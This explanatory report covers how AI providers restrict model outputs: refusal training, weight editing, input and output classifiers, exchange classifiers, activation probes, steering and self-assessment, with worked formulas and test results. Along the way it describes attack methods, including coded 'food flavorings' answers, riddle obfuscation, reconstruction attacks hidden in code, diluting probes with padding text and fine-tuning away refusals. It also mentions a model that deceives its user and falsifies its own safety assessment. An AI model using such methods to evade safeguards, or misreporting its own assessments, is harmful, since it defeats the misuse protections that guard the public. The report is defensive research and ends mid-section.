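# Prompt Filters, Output Classifiers, Activation Controls and Weight Editing as Safeguards at AI Companies

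## Where can a company restrict what a model produces?

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies run these models on their own servers and sell access through chat applications and programming interfaces. They restrict what customers can get from the models, including help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and usually enforce these restrictions in several ways at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one possible combination of safety training, input filters, output filters and content monitors.

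A student revising for an exam and someone who hopes to build a weapon might both ask, in exactly the same words, why some viruses spread through the air more easily than others. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and harmful ends, and these uses can overlap closely. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, an example given in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about the restrictions on its Claude Fable 5 model.

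### From prompt to answer

Before the question reaches the model, the provider's software places it after a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider or the application's developer) and any earlier turns of the conversation. The software then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers.

Those lists pass through a stack of layers. At each token's position the model keeps a running list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. In a notation close to that of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state after layer $\ell$ is

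$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + f_{\ell}$$

Here $a_{\ell}$ is the attention term, which brings in information from other tokens, so the state at "spread" can reflect the earlier word "viruses". The feed-forward term $f_{\ell}$ processes each position separately. The numbers a model computes inside its layers are its *activations*, and it computes them anew for each request. The *weights* are the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes $a_{\ell}$ and $f_{\ell}$. Training sets the weights, and they are the same for the student and the weapon-maker.

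After the last layer, the model turns its final state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one of them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next. A 300-word answer takes several hundred runs, so a provider can stop it partway through. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists that reasoning as a place to monitor, alongside inputs, internal computations and outputs.

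### What training puts into the weights

Developers build some restrictions into the model before it receives any request. In refusal training, they show the model examples of requests it should decline, or have people or other AI systems rate its answers, and adjust its weights toward the preferred behavior. The model then writes the refusal itself, without a separate system. A well-trained model would answer the virus question with the textbook explanation and decline a follow-up about altering a particular pathogen.

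Refusal training is the baseline that the other controls supplement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, its main weakness is that current methods change a model's surface behavior but leave the underlying capability in place, so a user who rephrases a request or splits it into steps may still get an answer. If developers train a model more heavily to refuse, they risk making it decline ordinary medical questions. Reducing one of these errors does not have to increase the other equally. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But training alone has not been enough so far, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for frontier models.

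*Weight editing* here means any change to a model's weights meant to remove or weaken a capability. A developer might use unlearning, which trains the model further on data chosen to overwrite what it knows about, for example, dangerous pathogens. Or the developer might use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the edit works, the model may give worse answers about airborne viruses to students as well as weapon-makers, because the edit applies no matter who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum classes unlearning as exploratory and finds that developers rely more on controls they apply after deployment.

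### Controls on a single request

An *input filter* examines the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. It is often a separate machine-learning model that checks incoming text against the application's policies, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes. A filter that receives only the virus question cannot tell the student from the weapon-maker. It has more information if it also receives the earlier turns, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages.

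The provider can also rewrite the prompt or add to it before the model receives it, which is called *prompt modification*. For example, it can add an instruction to keep answers about viruses at the level of a school textbook. The model then runs as usual on the modified prompt.

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe takes very little extra computation because the model already computes these activations and would normally discard them. A probe might flag the virus question before the model starts answering, or only once the answer moves from transmission in general to a specific pathogen.

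*Steering* changes activations during generation, usually by adding a vector (a list of numbers the same length as the state it modifies). A suitable vector might make the answer to the virus question vaguer or turn it into a refusal, without changing the prompt or the stored weights.

An *output classifier* is a separate model that scores the answer, often while the main model is still writing it, and can cut the answer off. The student would see the explanation of airborne spread start and then stop. An *exchange classifier* scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic adopted this design after attackers got models to replace the names of chemical reagents with "food flavorings", which made the answers look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request that set up the code.

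| Control | Acts on | Reads or alters | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Weights | Alters | Before release |
| Weight editing | Weights | Alters | Before release, or by attaching an adapter later |
| Input filter | Prompt | Reads | Before the answer |
| Prompt modification | Prompt | Alters | Before the answer |
| Activation probe | Activations | Reads | While the model processes the prompt or writes |
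| Steering | Activations | Alters | While the model processes the prompt or writes |
| Output classifier | Answer | Reads | During or after writing |
| Exchange classifier | Conversation and answer | Reads | During or after writing |

Probes and steering work differently, although people often group the second and third columns together as "internal controls". A probe only reads the model's activations, so it doesn't change the answer by itself. If it gives the virus question a high score but nothing acts on that score, the student still gets the same explanation. Steering changes the answer whether or not any system has judged the request harmful. A provider could apply it to all traffic or only when a detector fires.

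Companies' terminology adds to the confusion. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), "response steering" includes adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. This report calls this prompt modification, since it adds text to the prompt rather than a vector to the model's activations.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

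Most detectors produce a score, and the provider sets a *threshold*, the score at which it acts. A lower threshold stops more weapon-makers but also more students with legitimate questions. A *false positive* is a legitimate request that a safeguard treats as harmful, and a *false negative* is a harmful request that it lets through.

Anthropic erred heavily toward overblocking when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The next day, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got a weaker model instead (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). In August, Anthropic cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing by rewriting the rules that define the restricted area and retraining the classifier on them. Moving the classifier's threshold would have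 traded one kind of error for the other, whereas a classifier that separates the cases better can reduce false positives without letting through much more of what it should catch. Anthropic expected educational biology questions to pass far more often after the update, but it kept virology on its list of dual-use subjects, so the virus question is still close to the restricted area.

Some users deliberately try to cause false negatives. A *jailbreak* is an input or procedure that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, such as the "food flavorings" code. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests that the safeguards should block, so a person who finds one does not need a new jailbreak for each question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or harness that lets someone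 use the model as if it had no safeguards.

### What happens after a detection

Suppose that a detector has flagged the virus question. The provider still has to choose what the user gets.

A company can *block* the request or cut off the answer. To the user, this may look just like a refusal the model wrote itself. Anthropic returns the same stop reason, "refusal", to developers in both cases and uses a separate category field to show which classifier was responsible. A company can also use a *fallback*, which hands the request to a less capable model. At launch, flagged biology questions to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. Another option is *silent degradation*, which means deliberately weakening the answer without telling the user. Or the company can leave the answer unchanged and review or act on the user's account. Anthropic issues warnings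 and in severe cases closes accounts, and the Frontier Model Forum lists human review and, at the extreme, referral to law enforcement.

In principle, a provider can pair any detector with any of these responses. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company sets the response for each model and policy category, so one flagged request leads to a fallback and another to a plain decline.

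An internal control can therefore be visible to the user. In the system that Anthropic described in January 2026, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, and the user eventually sees an ordinary refusal. A control on the prompt can also go unnoticed, because when a classifier triggers extra instructions in the system prompt, the answer may look like any other and the mechanism does not require the provider to disclose the change.

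Anthropic changed how Fable 5 restricts one subject, the development of frontier language models. According to the system-card text quoted by Willison (2026), the company originally planned to limit the model's effectiveness invisibly through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". These methods act on the prompt, the activations and the weights, respectively. After protests, Anthropic switched within two days to a visible fallback. According to Anthropic's changelog for the revised system card, this safeguard no longer differed in nature from the model's other safeguards.

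Safeguards also vary in how visible they are to users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Through the programming interface, Anthropic names the model that answered and marks where the handoff happened. After a fallback, however, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour without a handoff marker, and a developer has to check the model name or the usage record to notice.

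### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes that the company runs the model. But some developers release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Whoever runs those weights also chooses the software around them, and can leave out the input filter, the output classifier, the probe and the steering. Good filters are available, including Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard families, but the developer has no technical means of making anyone install them.

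When a company releases a model's weights, only the safeguards built into them are included in the download, and whoever downloads the model can change those too. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning, and the Frontier Model Forum says refusal training can sometimes be undone with just dozens of harmful question-and-answer pairs. Removing dangerous material from the training data may be more durable, but a user who has the missing information from another source can still paste it into the prompt.

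Where someone runs an altered model affects which safeguards still apply. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls that belong to an outside platform can persist. A weapon-maker who runs a modified model on a rented cloud service may still have to get a question about a virus past that service's filters, but would face no filters when running the model on a home computer.

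Two Anthropic products show how much of a hosted model's restriction lies outside its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted people and organizations, an arrangement that GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* would count as access control. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Mythos 5.1 runs with more permissive safeguards in fields such as biology. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would not get its biology classifiers, which run on Anthropic's servers, and would have only the refusal training left to remove.

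## How do prompt filters and output classifiers decide what to block?

The filters that companies run on their servers range from lists of forbidden words to language models as large as the one they protect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists content filters, specially trained classifiers, general language models prompted to act as classifiers, and activation probes. These methods differ mainly in how much of a text's meaning they can take into account and how much computing they need.

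### From lists to language models

The simplest filter checks whether an input matches known prohibited material. When a user uploads an image to one of Anthropic's own products, Anthropic computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with databases of hashes of known child sexual abuse material. This works because the databases cover specific images that have already been identified.

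Matching words is less reliable. A list of blocked words that includes "virus" would block students as well as people trying to make weapons. Adding a toxin's name to the list would still miss anyone who writes in another language, or who calls the toxin "protein", as an attacker did in one of Anthropic's tests.

Developers can instead train a small classifier. They collect texts labeled harmful or harmless and adjust the classifier's weights until its scores fit the labels. The classifier can then score sentences that were not in its training data, but a small model may learn little more than the surface patterns of the examples. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared specialized filters on the market with general language models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. The general models did much better. The specialized filters caught some known jailbreak patterns,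 but sometimes detected almost none of the harmful questions that were written plainly or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

A provider can also give a large model a written policy along with the conversation and ask whether the conversation violates the policy. The provider can change what this *prompted classifier* looks for just by editing the policy. However, running a large model with long instructions on every exchange is expensive.

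### Training a classifier from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also began with prompted classifiers, but moved to language models fine-tuned for the task. The fine-tuned models needed less computation per request, and further training could fix particular weaknesses. The study was done at Anthropic, whose later classifiers build on it.

The method begins with a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifiers should restrict and what they should permit. The chemical-weapons version restricts categories such as purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and permits others such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The permitted categories are important for keeping false positives down, because without them a classifier could learn to treat all chemistry as suspect.

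The researchers then used a "helpful-only" language model, which had not been trained to refuse, to write the training examples. It produced queries across all the categories, and both harmful and harmless answers to each query. They prompted a second model to remove the cases where the first had refused anyway.

The researchers then used *augmentation* to create variants of each example that keep its meaning and therefore its label. They translated the texts into other languages, paraphrased them, varied the system prompt and wrapped the queries in known jailbreaks, often doing several of these at once. They also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new ones, including multi-turn attacks. Finally, they added harmless queries collected from contractors. When a new threat appears, the team can rewrite the rules and generate a new training set.

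The *input classifier* is a language model that receives the whole prompt inside a template describing the task, and classifies it by predicting the next token. The researchers also trained it to block prompts that set up a code or ask for an answer that nobody could understand without the prompt. They did this to protect the second classifier, which receives only the answer.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

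Users expect text to appear as the model writes it. If the output classifier needed the complete answer, the provider would have to withhold it until the end. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a classifier that gives a new score after every token. The score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful.

Take an answer of $T$ tokens, $t_{1:T}$, with a label $y$ that is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After the first $T'$ tokens the classifier produces a probability $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$. Training adjusts its weights to minimize

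$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The second term matters most. It sums the binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label, over every position in the answer. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as.

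A harmful answer often begins with words that seem harmless. "Wear gloves and work in a well-ventilated room" could begin a school experiment or a recipe for a weapon. In training, harmful answers that start this way raise the classifier's score at that point and harmless ones lower it, so the score should settle near the share of such openings that lead to harmful answers. As an answer continues and becomes more specific, its score rises or falls.

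The provider stops the answer the first time a score passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, say, the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.85 and 0.3 would end the answer at the third token, and the low fourth score would never matter. For this reason the researchers wanted the training to reflect the highest score so far as well as the current one. They used a mixture of the two:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_{\tau})$$

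Here $z_{\tau}$ is the classifier's raw score after $\tau$ tokens, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. Training on the maximum alone would correct the classifier at only one token per answer, which can make training unstable. So $\omega$ starts at 0, where every token counts separately, and rises until it reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Stopping an answer partway cannot undo what the user has already read. The software also has to stop the answer promptly once the classifier flags it. In the tests, one attack that looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to rely on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the flag.

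### How well the first version worked

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and people often run the results together.

| | Prototype | Later system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Attacked by | 183 active human testers | Machine-generated jailbreak prompts |
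| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success down from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |

To test the prototype, the company invited 405 people to a bounty program, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half the points that a model without safeguards would typically score on a checklist of technical details. The testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours and submitted 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions that met this standard, and nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five.

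Most of the best reports used one of two methods. Some testers reworded a question until it looked innocent, as in the "protein" example. Others got the model to write answers so long that they scored points on the checklist through length alone. Sharma and colleagues regard both mainly as ways of exploiting the grading. That seems right for the long answers, but when a reworded question gets a usable technical answer, the filter has also failed.

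The researchers also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different setups. Refusal training alone let 14% of them succeed, adding the input classifier brought this down to 2%, and both classifiers together brought it to 0.5%. (The first figure is low because the testers had written these prompts to get past classifiers, often by changing what the question meant.)

No company could sell a model that refuses 44% of its traffic, so for the later system the researchers expanded the list of permitted content and searched for new thresholds, one for each classifier, that together caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

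The researchers then tested this system with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the blog post about the study, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. To check that the classifiers had learned more than the tricks in their training data, the researchers had set aside 5,681 attempts using techniques that had not been used to augment that data. Some of these attempts were designed to get around classifiers.

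The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. These were more frequent on chemistry questions, so a chemist would encounter them more often than the average suggests. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model.

People spent thousands of hours testing a system too strict to sell, while the evidence for the practical system comes from generated attacks. A script that combines known tricks is a weaker test than a person who adapts to each block, so 4.4% probably underestimates how often determined people would succeed.

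The study also compared its trained classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which had 32 worked examples in its prompt. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. These results are compatible with *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, where general models beat specialized ones, because Anthropic's classifiers are general language models with further training. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers were more robust. Both studies fit the view that a filter needs to be built on a capable language model, and that specialized training then improves it.

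### When neither half looks harmful

Each of the two classifiers in this design receives only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this.

In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as the functions of a computer program, then asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. The input classifier receives a prompt that looks like a request to analyze code.

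In an *output obfuscation attack*, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. The "food flavorings" code was one example. Cunningham and colleagues give another, a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", which stand for hydrochloric acid, hydrogen and salt respectively. The model answers in the same language, so without the clues in the prompt, its instructions read like a story about the sea and the sun.

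Disguises like these also make the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get through and still receive incorrect chemistry. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that barely reduces the model's accuracy.

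An exchange classifier closes the gap because it receives both the prompt and the answer. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with everything that came before. Cunningham and colleagues did this without special training, by giving their ordinary input classifier the answer as well. They think this works against reconstruction attacks because the reassembled pieces often look like the ciphers that the classifier had already learned to block.

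Human testers then attacked both designs. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

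These numbers all favor exchange classifiers, but there are few of them. One system had only two vulnerabilities, so chance could easily explain a difference in rates of this size. The two systems also guarded different models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The mechanism is probably a better reason to believe in exchange classifiers, because a classifier that never receives the text containing the key can't decode the answer, however much it is trained.

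The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to process the answers. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced compute use by first screening all traffic with a check that needed less of it.

### Letting the model rate its own conversation

The model that wrote an answer has already processed both the prompt and the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this. After Claude responds, the company's software adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. Users do not see the assessment, and Claude continues the conversation without it.

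Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. As a language model processes text, its attention layers store intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. A separate classifier has different weights and cannot use these results, so it must process the whole conversation again. In self-assessment, the model reuses the cache and only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%.

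Zhang and colleagues compared the self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger prompted classifier. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't reflect misuse that both overlook. Both could well overlook the same misuse, because Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. 凤凰网 lists inherited blind spots among the method's limits.

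A false-positive rate of 1% also produces far more false alarms than correct flags when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, self-assessment would correctly flag about 780 out of a million conversations and wrongly flag almost 10,000. These flags would be a poor basis for refusing requests, and Cunningham and colleagues set their blocking classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The flags are still workable for deciding which conversations people should review first, especially with a priority score attached.

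Anthropic uses self-assessment to flag exchanges silently rather than to block answers. According to 凤凰网, the company tested it as a real-time block and found that it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who are blocked know that something in their last message triggered the block, and they can reword it until it gets through. A silent flag gives them no such feedback. The system groups each day's flags by organization and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to the safety team. This can also reveal misuse spread thinly over many conversations, which a classifier that scores one exchange at a time is likely to miss.

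A flag therefore usually leads to action against an account, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) treats separately from the real-time safeguards that block or limit outputs. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic reported them to the US clearinghouse for such material. In September, self-assessment led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate romance-and-investment scams.

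The approach seems to work better with larger models. In a test of four model sizes, again at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. It also works on kinds of misuse missing from the training data. When the researchers removed all fraud examples, Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model under review is also the reviewer. A separate classifier is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate, whereas self-assessment requires the model that accepted the attacker's framing to then see past it. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the harmful questions that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more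 than half. So a model may answer a question even though it can recognize the harm when asked directly. But those tests did not involve attackers who were trying to corrupt the assessment as well as the answer, and the objection is stronger when attackers do. It is strongest where the danger comes from the model itself, since a model that deceived its user could also give a false assessment. For this reason, O'Shei expects companies to keep separate controls alongside self-assessment.

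## How do activation probes detect misuse?

An activation probe is a short formula that turns activations the model has already computed into a score. Unlike self-assessment, it doesn't require running the model again to generate a verdict. The simplest version is small enough to work through by hand.

### One score for each token

A *linear probe* computes this at each token:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

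Here $h$ is the list of activations at that token, often taken from a single layer. The probe has a second list, $w$, with one number for each activation. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The probe then adds $b$, a constant that raises or lowers every score. The total, $z = w \cdot h + b$, is the *logit*, which can be any number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

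Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training produced $w = (0.8,\ 0.3,\ -0.4)$ and $b = -2$. At some token in the student's question about airborne viruses, $h$ might be $(2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$. The logit is $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.2 - 2 = -0.9$, and the score is 0.29. If the conversation moves on to altering a pathogen, $h$ might be $(4,\ 1,\ 0.5)$ at a later token. This gives a logit of 1.3 and a score of 0.79. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag the second token but not the first.

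To train a probe, researchers run labeled conversations through the model, record the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores fit the labels. The model's own weights do not change.

The model already computes $h$, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that uses all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The saving disappears for anyone who has to run the model just to get the activations, because that takes far more computation than running a small classifier.

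### How much can so simple a classifier catch?

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. All were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The best probes roughly matched or slightly outperformed a classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the model's final layer as a classifier worked better still, matching a separate classifier that needed about a quarter of the guarded model's computation. But about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and the other 2,500 or so came from people who had been trying to get past other classifiers. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well a probe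 withstands attacks aimed at the probe itself.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison made outside the large AI companies. The researchers trained probes on one layer of Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B to recognize "high-stakes" conversations, where an answer could have serious consequences. This category is broader than misuse, since it includes people asking for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them mostly on real ones.

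On average, the probes matched medium-sized language models (8 to 12 billion weights) on AUROC, with about a millionth of the computation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The probes scored above 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing. The gap between probes and language models was larger at the strict thresholds that a blocking filter needs. When 1% of ordinary conversations were flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should act alone when a false positive directly affects a user, and they see probes as a first filter, where a false positive only uses some extra computation.

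### From token scores to one verdict

A probe scores every token, but the provider has to decide about the whole prompt or answer. Averaging across tokens, the obvious method, fails on long texts. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens has a logit of 6 at each token, and the harmless text around it has a logit of −2 at each token. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2, which gives a score of 0.88. In a 10,000-token prompt with the same passage, the average is −1.96, which gives a score of 0.12. An attacker could get past this probe by pasting in a few files of ordinary code. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the averaging probe did worse than even the smallest separate classifier.

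Taking the highest score instead has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more tokens that could produce a false spike. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the probe about 59% of the time.

Most of the better designs average over a short stretch and then take the highest of those averages. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an *exponential moving average*, which updates a running score at every token:

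$$\text{EMA}_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the new token's score and $\alpha$ determines how quickly earlier scores lose influence. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and used the running score's highest value. Neighboring tokens dilute an isolated spike, but a harmful passage that continues for many tokens raises the running score however much harmless text surrounds it.

### Training a probe to follow a conversation

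*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Anthropic paper from January 2026 that introduced exchange classifiers, builds this idea into the training of the probe. The first change is *logit smoothing*. During training, the researchers replaced each token's logit with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it have logits of −2, the smoothed logit is −1.4 and the score is only 0.20. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. Once the probe is running, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it stores only one number between tokens.

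The second change is a *weighted loss*. The output classifier described earlier scores a harmless opening by how often such openings lead to harm. For the probe, the researchers wanted the opening to score as harmless until something harmful appeared, even though the training labels apply to whole exchanges. They minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \alpha_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

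As before, $y$ is the label and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the penalty for a score that doesn't match the label. The weight $\alpha_t$ is largest where the probe is most confident of harm. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates there, and the researchers set it to 1.

If three positions have smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets almost 99% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, training barely penalizes the two low scores, so the probe doesn't have to flag the harmless opening. When the exchange is harmless, nearly the whole penalty falls on the third position, which the probe confidently misjudged. This weighting fits how the system is used, since a single flag is enough to end an answer.

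The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges collected from human testers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Each change improved on a plain probe, and combining them worked best. A probe that used all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks through, and probes on fewer layers let through more. The full probe beat a small external classifier and almost matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which would be a serious defect if the probe were the only check.

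### Passing suspicious exchanges to a second check

In the production system that the paper describes, the probe therefore doesn't refuse anything by itself. It scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second-stage classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final logit is a weighted sum of the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

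If a toxicology student's question gets a score of 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the final logit is −0.7, and the question would pass at a threshold of 0.5. If the classifier gives it 1 instead, the final logit is 1.55, and the system would refuse.

Combining a probe with an external classifier works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. In one study, a probe and an external classifier ranked jailbreak attempts more differently than two external classifiers did. The probe and one external classifier together also outperformed two external classifiers, even though running two classifiers took more compute.

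Anyone who reads about this work soon meets two sets of headline figures. The preprint's abstract reports a 40-fold saving in computation and a refusal rate of 0.05%, as does the abstract in the published proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference's web page for the paper has a different abstract, with a 5.4-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.036%. These describe two different systems, which both appear in the full paper:

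| System | Compute (old pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

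The 5.4-fold saving and the 0.036% figure are for a cascade of two external classifiers with no probe, while the 40-fold saving and the 0.05% figure are for the production system, which includes the probe. Both savings are relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The abstract on the web page mentions probes only as a further exploration, so it probably dates from an earlier version of the paper.

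The cost of a cascade is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + p \times c_2$$

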